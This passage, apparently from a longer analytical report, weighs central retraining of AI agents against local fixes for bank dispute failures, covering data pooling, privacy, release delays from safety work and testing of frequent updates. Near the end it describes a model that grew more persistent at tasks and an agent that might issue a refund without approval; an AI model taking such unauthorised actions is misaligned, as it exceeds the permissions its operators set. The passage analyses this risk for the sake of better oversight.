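With central retraining, one customer's failure can lead to a fix for all of them. A developer can also collect examples faster than a single workplace can. The bank would need about 200 days to see 20 examples of a one-in-10,000 request, but a developer with 1,000 such banks would see 20 in about five hours. Retraining would also help a bank that had never had the problem, because its agent would get the request right the first time, even with no past cases of its own to learn from.

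Like pooled lessons, retraining works only for failures that many workplaces share, not for one bank's own rules. It could still teach the agent to look up the local policy and to check whether one request blocks another before starting either. That might prevent many of the failures, but the agent would still have to get the policy itself from the bank's documents or notes.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could learn local habits. But each version would have much less data to learn from, which is the problem central training was supposed to solve.

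The developer also has to see the failure. A bank may be unwilling, or legally unable, to send its customers' conversations and account records to the developer. The bank could remove personal details first, but those details may have caused the failure. If an unusual series of transactions triggered an obscure exception, a record without the transactions would look like an ordinary request that the agent got wrong for no apparent reason.

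### How soon a fix reaches the bank

Some rules change faster than developers release models. If releases are T days apart and each takes L days to train and test, a failure that appears at a random time has to wait an average of

$$\frac{T}{2} + L$$

days for a fix. With a release every 60 days and 30 days of preparation, the average wait is also 60 days. An agent that mishandles eight disputes a day, as in the earlier example, would make 480 more mistakes before the fix arrived, whereas a note could prevent most of them from the next day. For a rule that changes every month, the fix would usually be out of date on arrival.

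Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that retraining can be fast enough for most purposes. At the leading developers, safety work has recently been a larger constraint. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. Later that month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) said that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. If the fix for the bank's dispute problem is part of a new frontier model, it has to wait for that model's release, even though the problem has nothing to do with misuse.

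Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is a separate decision and doesn't hold up fixes to existing models.

Some of these checks also concern reliability. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds may fail less often, but it may also be more likely to issue a refund without approval. A developer that trained only on tasks the agent had failed to complete could easily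 make such unauthorised actions more likely.

A developer could avoid most of the delay by making small updates to a model it has already released, as Cursor does, but it would have to decide how much to test each update. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. A new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 versions a year, and nobody could fully assess each one. But if small updates only have to pass automatic tests, losses too small for the tests to detect can add up. For example, if each update lowered success on some rare kind of request by a tenth of a percentage point, the loss would reach five points after about ten days. Comparing each version with one from several months earlier, as well as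 with the previous one, would help catch this.
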